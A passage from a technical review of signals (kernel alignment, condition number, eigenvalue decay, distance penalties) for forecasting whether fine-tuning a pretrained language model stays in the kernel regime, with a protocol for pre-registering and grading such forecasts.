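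The raw value yᵀKy grows with the size of the gradients, so comparing models or prompts requires normalizing it. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) divides it by the sizes of the kernel and the labels, giving yᵀKy / (‖K‖‖y‖²). Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*, instead use the correlation between the entries of the kernel matrix and those of a matrix with +1 for pairs of examples that share a label and −1 for pairs that don't. This correlation also works for more than two classes.

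Alignment predicts how fast training starts. Let r = y − f₀(X) be the difference between the labels and the pretrained output. With squared loss, the linearized model's loss initially falls at a rate proportional to rᵀKr. For test error, Deshpande and colleagues consider a score that uses the inverse of the kernel instead:

(1/N) rᵀK⁻¹r = (1/N) Σₖ (r · vₖ)² / sₖ

Here N is the number of examples, and vₖ and sₖ are the kernel's eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The score is high if much of the remaining error lies in directions with small eigenvalues. The score comes from a bound on the test error of wide networks with random weights. Deshpande and colleagues treat it as a score rather than a bound because pretrained networks don't meet the bound's conditions.

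The quantity rᵀK⁻¹r is also the squared distance that the linearized model's weights must move to fit the training examples exactly. It relates more directly to the kernel regime than alignment does, because gradients can change more when the weights move farther. Chizat and colleagues' criterion κ includes an estimate of the same distance.

The two-input model f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, with inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), shows how far the measures can disagree:

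| Task | rᵀKr | Normalized alignment of r | (1/N) rᵀK⁻¹r |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x₂ (features change a lot) | 8.08 | 0.51 | 24.8 |
| y = 1.2x₁ + 0.01x₂ (features barely change) | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Raw alignment is 25 times as high on y = x₂, the task that changes the features most. To learn this task, the model has to remove x₁ from its output, and the loss falls quickly at first because x₁ lies in the kernel's strong direction. Normalizing the alignment puts the tasks in the right order, but only the inverse score shows how different they are, because it gives the most weight to the part of the task in the weak direction.

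The same property makes the inverse score fragile. One mislabelled example can add error in a direction with a tiny eigenvalue, and that error can dominate the sum. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, use alignment instead, which avoids the smallest eigenvalues. They prove that the square of the corresponding norm of the target function f is at least ‖f‖⁴ divided by the alignment of f. Poor alignment therefore guarantees a large norm, but the norm can also be large when alignment is good, as y = x₂ shows.

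Their experiments come close to testing whether alignment forecasts feature learning. They labelled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of one kernel eigenfunction at a time, creating a series of tasks with steadily falling alignment, and trained several image networks on each task from random weights. The networks and their linearized versions both became less accurate as alignment fell. A ResNet-18 also took longer to fit the poorly aligned tasks, and its weights moved farther from their initial values.

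The distance moved is only indirect evidence about features, since a linear model's weights can move a long way without changing its gradients. Alignment also failed to predict whether networks or their linearized versions would do better. The linearized models were much more accurate on the eigenfunction tasks, but convolutional networks beat their linearized versions on another series of tasks, where a single direction in the input determined the label. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the networks' poor results on the first series to changes in the kernel during training. Alignment can therefore be used to rank tasks by difficulty, but not to predict whether the kernel gap will be positive or negative.

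Deshpande and colleagues tested alignment as a way to choose a pretrained model for a given task. They collected 30 image classifiers pretrained on eight datasets and scored each one using at most 25 images per class. The scores identified the best model to fine-tune within seven attempts. However, a version that replaced gradients with last-layer activations ranked the models best, so using gradients did not clearly help predict accuracy. Scoring all 30 models with gradients took 8.7 times as long as fine-tuning a single ImageNet model on the full data, while scoring them with activations took 0.4 times as long.

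Alignment at the pretrained weights also doesn't measure any improvement during training. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* suggests defining useful feature learning as an increase in alignment over its initial value. A low initial value leaves room for an increase but doesn't cause one. In deep linear networks with small initial weights, Shan and Bordelon predict a stronger increase in deeper networks, so alignment could increase by different amounts in two models with the same initial alignment but different depths.

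### Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues take another approach. Instead of asking whether fine-tuning will stay in the kernel regime, they add a penalty that pushes it to stay there. The model minimizes

‖f(X; θ) − Y‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

where μ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. Let E be the initial error ‖f₀(X) − Y‖, L a bound on how fast the output changes with the weights, and M a bound on how fast the gradient changes. After training time t, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove:

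```
weights:  ‖θₜ − θ₀‖     ≤ 2LE · (1 − e^(−μt)) / μ
outputs:  ‖fₜ − f_lin,ₜ‖ ≤ 2L²E (4ME/μ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−μt)) / μ)
```

Without a penalty, the bound on the weights grows in proportion to training time t, and the bound on the outputs grows as t². With a penalty of strength μ, the bound on the weights never exceeds 2LE/μ, and the bound on the outputs grows only as t. A penalty of at least 2LE/r therefore keeps the weights within a radius r for any length of training.

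If L, M and E are all 1 and t = 10, the bound on the outputs is 400 without a penalty, 90 for μ = 1, 28 for μ = 10 and just over 20 for μ = 1,000. It never falls below 20 because the penalty in the proof applies only to the fine-tuned model. A very strong penalty keeps that model near its starting point while the linearized model continues to learn. Even 20 is far above the initial error of 1, so in this case the bound doesn't show that the two models end up close together.

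The bound is also hard to evaluate for a real model. The paper estimates that RoBERTa-base's output changes with its input at a rate of about 0.02, but L concerns changes in the weights.

The LoRA experiments on RoBERTa-base covered SST-2 and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. "Moved" is the distance of the weights from their pretrained values, and "off linear" is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models.

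| μ | CoLA: moved | CoLA: off linear | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: moved | SST-2: off linear | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.25 | 79.4 | 0.42 | 2.96 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0 |
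| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |

A stronger penalty always kept the weights closer to their starting values, as the theory predicts, but it didn't always keep the outputs closer to those of the linearized model. On SST-2, every penalty from 0.1 to 2 moved the outputs farther from the linearized model's than using no penalty, and only penalties of 5 or more brought them closer. On CoLA, every penalty brought them closer, but stronger penalties didn't always have a larger effect.

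Penalties up to 10 barely reduced accuracy on either task. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues suggest that equally good linearized solutions exist close to the pretrained weights. Their training method may also have helped, because it switches the penalty off whenever moving farther from those weights would still lower the loss. The bound on the outputs assumes a constant penalty, plain gradient descent and squared loss, while the experiments used this switching penalty with AdamW and cross-entropy.

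The penalty also changes what a poor kernel fit predicts. If fine-tuning can't leave the kernel regime, a poor fit predicts low accuracy, because the model can't learn the tangent features it lacks. Without the penalty, the same fit might predict that the features will change. As Rahimi Afzal and colleagues point out, the linearity analysis covers only penalized fine-tuning, so it can't forecast ordinary fine-tuning. A practitioner who wants to keep the pretrained tangent features might still choose to impose the kernel regime rather than forecast it.

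### The condition number

Once fine-tuning is close to linear, its result depends on the kernel. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues propose predicting it from the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a regularization strength λ to both:

condition number = (s_max + λ) / (s_min + λ)

They base this on a bound for kernel regression's loss on its own training examples:

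(λ‖Y‖ / (λ + s_max))² ≤ training loss ≤ (λ‖Y‖ / (λ + s_min))²

A low condition number brings the two limits close together. But in their experiments the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, which puts the upper limit at about ‖Y‖², the loss of a model that outputs zero for every input. The condition number mostly reflected the largest eigenvalue, s_max, and a larger s_max reduces the lower limit. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect a higher loss when the condition number is high.

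The condition number also does not depend on the labels. In the two-input model with small λ, it is about 100 for both y = x₂ and y = 1.2x₁ + 0.01x₂, and it would be the same for random labels, because the inputs and the kernel are the same in each case.

Its advantage is cost. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it from 32 random training examples and 36,800 LoRA parameters:

| Task | Seconds to compute the kernel | Seconds to fine-tune |
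|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33 | 187 |
| SST-2 | 63 | 794 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 55 | 1,541 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 245 | 46,096 |

Fitting the kernel on a full training set would take far longer. A small sample seems adequate for a rough estimate of the condition number, since five different samples gave values between 26 and 37 in the one setting tested.

They then compared the condition number with accuracy after ten passes through the data. They varied which layers LoRA trained, and whether it trained the query and value matrices or the key matrices of the attention heads. Each cell gives the condition number and then the accuracy:

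| Trained parameters | CoLA | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, query and value | 11,618 / 73.15 | 5,195 / 83.48 | 274 / 88.20 | 179 / 89.56 |
| Layers 0 and 11, query and value | 9,490 / 73.15 | 6,413 / 82.79 | 4,167 / 88.24 | 5,899 / 89.50 |
| Layers 0, 5 and 11, query and value | 7,503 / 73.44 | 6,792 / 82.68 | 1,336 / 88.21 | 1,277 / 89.49 |
| Layers 0, 5 and 11, key | 2,320 / 73.25 | 451 / 83.60 | 39 / 88.23 | 10 / 89.49 |

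For the same trained parameters, tasks with a lower condition number nearly always had higher accuracy. Three of the four rows follow this order exactly, and in the row for layers 0 and 11 only Yelp and IMDb are out of order. But the rows are not independent tests, because they all compare the same four tasks, and a random ranking of four tasks would match the accuracy order one time in 24. The tasks also differ in text length and amount of training data.

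The relationship between condition number and accuracy no longer holds when the task stays the same and the trained parameters change. On Yelp, the condition number varies by a factor of more than 100 while accuracy stays between 88.20% and 88.24%, and the highest accuracy occurs at the highest condition number. On IMDb, the setting with the lowest condition number ties for the lowest accuracy. The CoLA results differ by only three of the 1,043 validation sentences. SST-2 is the only task on which accuracy follows the condition number in perfect order, and its accuracies span less than one percentage point.

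Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that comparisons between different sets of trained parameters are unfair because they kept λ fixed, when it should change with the model's complexity. This explanation is reasonable, but there is still no tested rule for using the condition number to choose which parameters to train. They also propose choosing layers by how much each would raise the kernel's largest eigenvalue. On CoLA, this criterion favored layers 0 and 7, and training those layers also gave the lowest training loss among the options they compared.

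Two small text-generating models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, gave similar results across tasks. With GPT-2, accuracy rose as the condition number fell across three tasks. With OPT-125M, however, IMDb had a lower condition number than Yelp (210 against 310) but much lower accuracy (70.0% against 82.1%). *Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization*, an abstract on the same research, calls the condition number "a reliable predictor of downstream performance". The evidence shows only that it ranked a handful of classification tasks in roughly the right order.

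### Eigenvalue decay

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, by Sun and Raskutti, uses the shape of the whole spectrum. Its main theorem bounds the squared error of a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on N examples of a regression task. If the network is wide enough and training stops at the right time, the error is at most of order 1/√N with high probability.

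The error has three sources. Stopping too early leaves part of the task unlearned, training for too long fits noise, and changes in the kernel add an error that accumulates with every step. This would explain why a few passes through the data are often enough. But nobody can compute the theorem's stopping time in practice, so training in the experiments ended when the loss on held-out data stopped improving.

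Sun and Raskutti expect a faster rate of learning when the eigenvalues shrink quickly. If the k-th eigenvalue is at most of order k^(−2β), with β above one half, then

squared error ≤ O(N^(−2β/(2β+1)))

A kernel with a steep spectrum has only a few strong directions, so the model needs fewer examples to learn how much of each to use. The theorem assumes that the kernel can represent the change the task requires. If that change lies mostly in weak directions, the constant in front of the rate becomes large, and β doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the labels.

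They estimated β for GPT-Neo-1.3B from 100 random examples of each of six tasks:

| Task | Type | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| SemRel | Relatedness of two sentences (regression) | 0.60 |
| STS-2012 | Similarity of two sentences (regression) | 0.58 |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences (regression) | 0.54 |
| Amazon Reviews | Positive or negative | 0.62 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 0.55 |
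| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 0.51 |

In both groups of three, the task with the highest β did best for a given amount of data and the one with the lowest β did worst. Amazon Reviews reached nearly its best accuracy with fewer than 500 examples, while RTE improved slowest.

The differences in β are too small to explain this. According to the formula, ten times as many examples cut the error bound by a factor of 3.6 on Amazon Reviews and 3.2 on RTE. The learning curves differ much more, probably because GPT-Neo already represents sentiment well and implication poorly, which would affect the formula's constant. Other differences between the tasks also affect the ranking. For instance, always answering "yes" beats a coin flip on MRPC but not on RTE.

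The rule that favors fast eigenvalue decay also conflicts with the rule that favors a low condition number. If 32 eigenvalues follow k^(−2β) exactly, the ratio of the largest to the smallest is 34 for β = 0.51 and 74 for β = 0.62, so the decay rule predicts better fine-tuning at β = 0.62 and the condition-number rule predicts it at β = 0.51. The experiments don't contradict each other directly, because the reported condition numbers mainly reflect the size of the largest eigenvalue relative to λ, while β measures the slope of the spectrum. But a spectrum without labels evidently doesn't determine how well fine-tuning will go.

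The theory has a more basic limit as a forecast of feature learning, because under its assumptions the kernel of a wide network provably barely changes during fine-tuning, whatever the value of β. In the proof, the pretrained weights are also very close to their random initialization, and get closer as the network gets wider. Pretraining would then be in the kernel regime too, which is hard to reconcile with how much real language models learn from it.

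### Predicting accuracy and predicting feature change

A signal can predict accuracy well and still reveal nothing about features. Noisy labels lower accuracy without requiring new features, and a model can reach high accuracy by changing its features a great deal. The evidence for each signal is therefore uneven:

| Signal | Uses the labels? | Tested against loss or accuracy | Tested against change in the model |
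|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | Yes | Yes, on 14 language tasks | Only by the comparison with linearization failures above |
| Kernel fit | Yes | Yes, on 14 language tasks | Yes, against linearization and kernel change |
| Alignment | Yes | Yes, on image tasks | Only against distance moved, from random weights |
| Condition number | No, except through a trained head | Yes, on four language tasks | No |
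| Eigenvalue decay | No, except through a trained head | Yes, on six language tasks | No |

The size of the output derivative before fine-tuning is another candidate signal, because Ren and colleagues related a similar quantity to changes in a model's activations. None of these tests looked for new internal features.

These signals also leave out the learning rate, because no property of the pretrained kernel depends on it. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) lists the learning rate among the factors that determine whether training is lazy. AG News is a likely example, since the kernel solves it but fine-tuning with Adam usually fails the linearization test. A forecast has to specify the optimizer and learning rate, or it may be wrong about a task that the kernel describes well.

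## Running the forecast and grading it

Before testing such a forecast, a team has to fix the training setup. There seems to be no published standard for validating forecasts of feature learning. The closest guidance comes from work on predicting accuracy, and much of it applies here too.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) recommends that researchers declare their analysis plan before carrying it out, and offers a two-phase protocol for doing so. Without a plan, researchers may make data-dependent choices or leak information from the test set, and either can invalidate an estimate of how well a predictor works.

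Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, took similar precautions on a large scale. They predicted the test score of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language model from 24 measurements, 14 describing the dataset and 10 taken from a 100-step trial run. They held out 370 of more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs for testing and chose the measurements without looking at those 370. They also averaged each score over three random seeds. Their method's root-mean-square error on the held-out runs was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the best simpler method they tested.

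### A protocol

1. List the tasks to forecast, and set any thresholds on other tasks.
2. For each task, fix the prompt, label words, training sets, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of steps.
3. Choose the outcome, the way to measure it and the value that will count as feature learning.
4. Compute the kernel fit on the same training sets, using the kernel that matches the optimizer, and compute the baselines.
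5. Write down a probability of feature learning for each task, and date the record.
6. Fine-tune on at least five training sets per task.
7. Have someone who hasn't seen the forecasts measure the outcome.
8. Score the probabilities and report every task, including any that went wrong.

Step 2 is difficult because practitioners usually search for good settings. Malladi and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best of eight checkpoints, so nobody could have known the final learning rate or training length in advance. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each combination of dataset and settings as a separate run to predict. A forecaster could likewise make one forecast for AG News at a learning rate of 0.00001 and another at 0.00005. A team that keeps the search should forecast the result of the whole search and also measure the outcome at the final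 training step, since the model has had less time to change at an early checkpoint.

*Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) points out that most scores for choosing a pretrained model focus on training all the parameters and may lead to poor choices for other fine-tuning methods. A team that plans to use LoRA should therefore grade its forecasts on LoRA runs.

The Brier score is a simple choice for step 8. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for feature learning and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the features change and 0.49 if they don't.

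### An outcome independent of the fit

If the forecast and the outcome are both calculated from the same score, they can agree even when the forecast has predicted nothing. Suppose the pretrained model scores 50%, kernel regression 65%, and the linearized model at the fine-tuned weights 62%. If fine-tuning scores 70%, kernel regression reaches 93% of that score, and the run passes the linearization test, whose threshold is 60%. Raising only the fine-tuned score, to 76%, lowers the kernel's share to 86% and raises the test's threshold to 63%, so the run now has both a poor kernel fit and a failed linearization test.

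Kernel change avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on accuracy. But it does depend on the pretrained kernel, so a mistake in computing that kernel could affect both the forecast and the outcome. The team should measure the change on inputs that the regression didn't use. It should also record cosine similarity, which separates a change in the kernel's direction from growth in its size.

Kernel change is the wrong outcome to forecast if the concern is new internal mechanisms, because strengthening an old feature also changes the kernel. The team could instead count a direction in the fine-tuned model's activations as a new mechanism if removing it clearly lowers accuracy and the pretrained model's activations don't predict it.

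The team has to set both thresholds in advance and limit how many directions it will try, since a long enough search may find one that passes by chance. It could use the kernel eigenvectors studied by Lin to choose which directions to try, but it shouldn't use them to decide the outcome, because they come from the same kind of kernel as the forecast.

### Grading a simple rule

The results of Malladi and colleagues allow a trial grading. The rule flags a task if kernel regression reaches less than 90% of fine-tuned performance, and the outcome is an average kernel change of at least 2.0. For SGD with 64 examples per class, the 14 tasks divide as follows:

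| | Kernel change of 2.0 or more | Kernel change below 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 (TREC) | 2 (MNLI, SNLI) |
| Not flagged | 0 | 11 |

This grading is retrospective: it describes how well a rule sorts published results, and nobody made a forecast. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for assessing the risk of bias in medical prediction models. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool, it examines, among other things, whether the predictors are available at the time of intended use. The 90% rule fails this check because it needs the fine-tuned score.

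Precision is the share of flagged tasks that had a large kernel change, here 1 of 3, or 33%. Recall is the share of tasks with a large kernel change that the rule flagged, here 1 of 1, or 100%. The exact 95% confidence intervals run from 1% to 91% for precision and from 2.5% to 100% for recall.

One positive case is too few to judge the rule. Someone who flagged three of the 14 tasks at random would include TREC 21% of the time and get the same precision and recall. The precision also depends heavily on the cutoff. At 84% the rule flags only TREC and has a precision of 100%, while at 93% it flags QNLI in addition to the original three tasks and has a precision of 25%.

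The rule shows the same weakness when it is turned into probabilities. Giving each flagged task a probability of 1/3 and every other task zero yields an average Brier score of 0.048, better than the 0.066 from giving every task the base rate of 1/14. But both sets of probabilities were calculated using the outcomes of the tasks being scored. When each task's probability is estimated from the other 13 tasks instead, the rule scores 0.107, worse than the base rate's 0.077. Without TREC, no task has a large change, so both methods give TREC a probability of zero. The rule also gives MNLI and SNLI a probability of 1/2 each, solely because of TREC's large change.

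The usual approximation gives the number of flagged tasks needed to estimate a precision p to within 15 percentage points:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / 0.15²

This number is largest at p = 0.5, at about 43 flagged tasks. If the rule kept flagging three tasks in 14, finding 43 would take about 200 tasks. Estimating recall equally well would take 43 tasks with a large kernel change, or about 600 tasks in total if one in 14 has such a change. Extra training sets for the same task are a poor substitute for new tasks.

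Precision can be low for a rare outcome even if the predictor is accurate. Of Luo and colleagues' held-out runs, 38% scored above 55%, and the reported rates imply that nearly all the runs their predictor selected at that threshold scored above it. Only 2.9% of the held-out runs scored above 70%, and about 28% of the runs selected at that threshold did.

### Baselines to beat

The simplest baseline follows the base rate and predicts a small kernel change for every task. It gets one more task right than the 90% rule does.

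Two other baselines are the model's accuracy before training (zero-shot accuracy) and the size of the training set. For a fair comparison with the 90% rule, each can flag three tasks. The table shows how many of the three had each outcome:

| Rule | Tasks flagged | Large kernel change | Failed linearization on most training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel below 90% of fine-tuning | TREC, MNLI, SNLI | 1 | 3 |
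| Lowest score before training | TREC, SST-5, MRPC | 1 | 2 |
| Largest training set | TREC, SST-5, AG News | 1 | 1 |

All three rules forecast kernel change equally well. TREC has the lowest score before training, 27.4%, and the largest training set, because it has the most classes. It trained for three times as many steps as the two-class tasks, so its large kernel change may partly reflect the longer training. To separate these effects, a team could train TREC for as many steps as a two-class task, or train a two-class task for as many steps as TREC.

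The 90% rule is the best predictor for linearization, but this is the outcome that, like the rule, uses the fine-tuned score. The kernel fit alone doesn't have that advantage. Its rank correlation with the number of linearization failures across all 14 tasks is −0.56, compared with −0.67 for the score before training.

The baselines need as much care as the kernel. In *Newer is not always better*, Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021) used about 164,000 fine-tuning trials to evaluate scores that predict how well a pretrained model will transfer to a new task. They traced the poor results of the H-score, a common baseline, to a problem in estimating covariances. Correcting this problem raised the H-score's correlation with performance by up to 80 percentage points and made the score competitive with the best measure.

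Small samples cause similar problems. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) describes a score called SFDA that can collapse all the examples of a class onto a single point when there are fewer examples per class than activations. RoBERTa-base has 768 activations in its last layer, so this could happen on a task with 64 examples per class.

The ranking of predictors may also depend on how one tests them. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) compared scores of this kind across 715,000 variations of the experimental setup. Even small variations changed which score ranked best, and no score was best in every scenario. They recommend aggregating results over many experiments. A team that tests a kernel forecast should therefore report every baseline on every outcome it chose in advance, including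 those where a baseline predicts better than the kernel.

The 90% rule could become a forecast if a predicted score replaced the fine-tuned one. Luo and colleagues predicted scores with an error of 1.5 points in their main experiment. That error would be small enough, since the kernel gaps on the three flagged tasks range from 8 to 15 points. But their method learns from past fine-tuning runs and also needs a short trial run of training on each new task. When they had only 400 runs, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the error rose to 5 points, which is larger than the kernel gap on ten of the 14 tasks.

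### A bad prompt or a missing feature

The prompt can cause a low fit, so the team should write several prompts in advance and repeat the fit with each, using the same training sets. It helps to vary the template and the label words separately. For TREC, one could keep the label words and add a phrase such as "This question is about a ___" after the question, adapted from the AG News template, "This article is about ___ news".

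If any of the prompts gives a good fit on held-out data, the pretrained tangent features are sufficient for the task, and the other prompts caused the poor fits. The team can then fine-tune with the better prompt and make a new forecast for that run. If it keeps a poor prompt, the features may change during training even though the task doesn't require them to.

A low fit with every prompt suggests that a tangent feature is missing or too weak, but the data could also be the cause. The team can look for wrong labels and check whether the fit is still rising as the number of examples grows. If fine-tuning also scores poorly with every prompt, the data are the more likely cause.

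Failure with every prompt is stronger evidence of a missing feature when more prompts have been tried. Suppose the tangent features are sufficient and each reasonable prompt independently has probability q of giving a good fit. Then m prompts all fail with probability (1 − q)^m. For five prompts, this is 3% if q = 0.5 but 33% if q = 0.2, so five failures would be weak evidence of a missing feature if good prompts for the task are hard to write.

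Differences between prompts also have to be larger than the noise. With 16 examples per class, replacing the manual prompt with a null prompt lowers the kernel's average on SST-2 by 10 points, about five times the standard error of the difference. The same change on RTE lowers it by 4.5 points, just under two standard errors, so chance could explain much of it.

### Signs that something went wrong

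| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel fit is well below the pretrained model's score | Solver or tuning | Apply a very strong penalty, which should return the pretrained score |
| Two similar kernels give very different fits | Solver for the asymmetric kernel | Refit with a symmetric kernel |
| A tiny training step doesn't change the outputs as the kernel predicts | Wrong layers or label words, or dropout left on | Recompute the kernel with the exact training setup |
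| The fit rises steeply with more examples | Too few examples | Plot the fit at several training sizes |
| The fit varies widely between training sets | Unlucky tuning or sampling | Add training sets and report each result |
| The fit is good with one prompt and poor with another | Prompt | Vary the template and label words separately |
| The fit is good but the kernel changes a lot | High learning rate, long training or growth in scale | Lower the rate, and compare cosine similarity at several steps |
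| One run dominates the average kernel change | Outlier or entries close to zero | Report the median and inspect the largest ratios |
| The forecast works only at one cutoff | Cutoff chosen after seeing the results | Test the same cutoff on new tasks |

The team should run the first three checks before recording a probability. If it finds a mistake after fine-tuning, it should keep the original forecast in the record and report the corrected one separately.

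### What a forecast of no feature learning allows

If a team's past forecasts have proved reliable and a new one gives a low probability of kernel change, the team could use the pretrained kernel to estimate which training examples matter, and save time-consuming analysis of the model's internals for tasks with higher probabilities. If those past forecasts were about whether new internal mechanisms would form, the team could also start from its existing analysis of the pretrained model and spot-check whether that analysis still holds.

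A forecast of no feature learning doesn't justify skipping tests of the fine-tuned model's behavior. A model can learn new behavior with a fixed kernel, as the letter-counting example showed. Luo and colleagues similarly warn that their predictor shouldn't serve as a safety filter because it doesn't assess factuality, safety or the purpose of the training.

The forecast applies only to the chosen outcome and training setup. A low probability for SGD with 64 examples per class is weak evidence about what would happen with Adam, 512 examples per class or a longer run.

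Even within the trial grading's setup, the evidence for trusting an unflagged task is weak. None of the 11 unflagged tasks had a large kernel change, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate of such misses has an upper limit of 28%. Lowering that limit to 5% would require 72 unflagged tasks with no misses. If the graded outcome is linearization instead of kernel change, the rule has already missed several of the 11, including QNLI, MPQA and MRPC.
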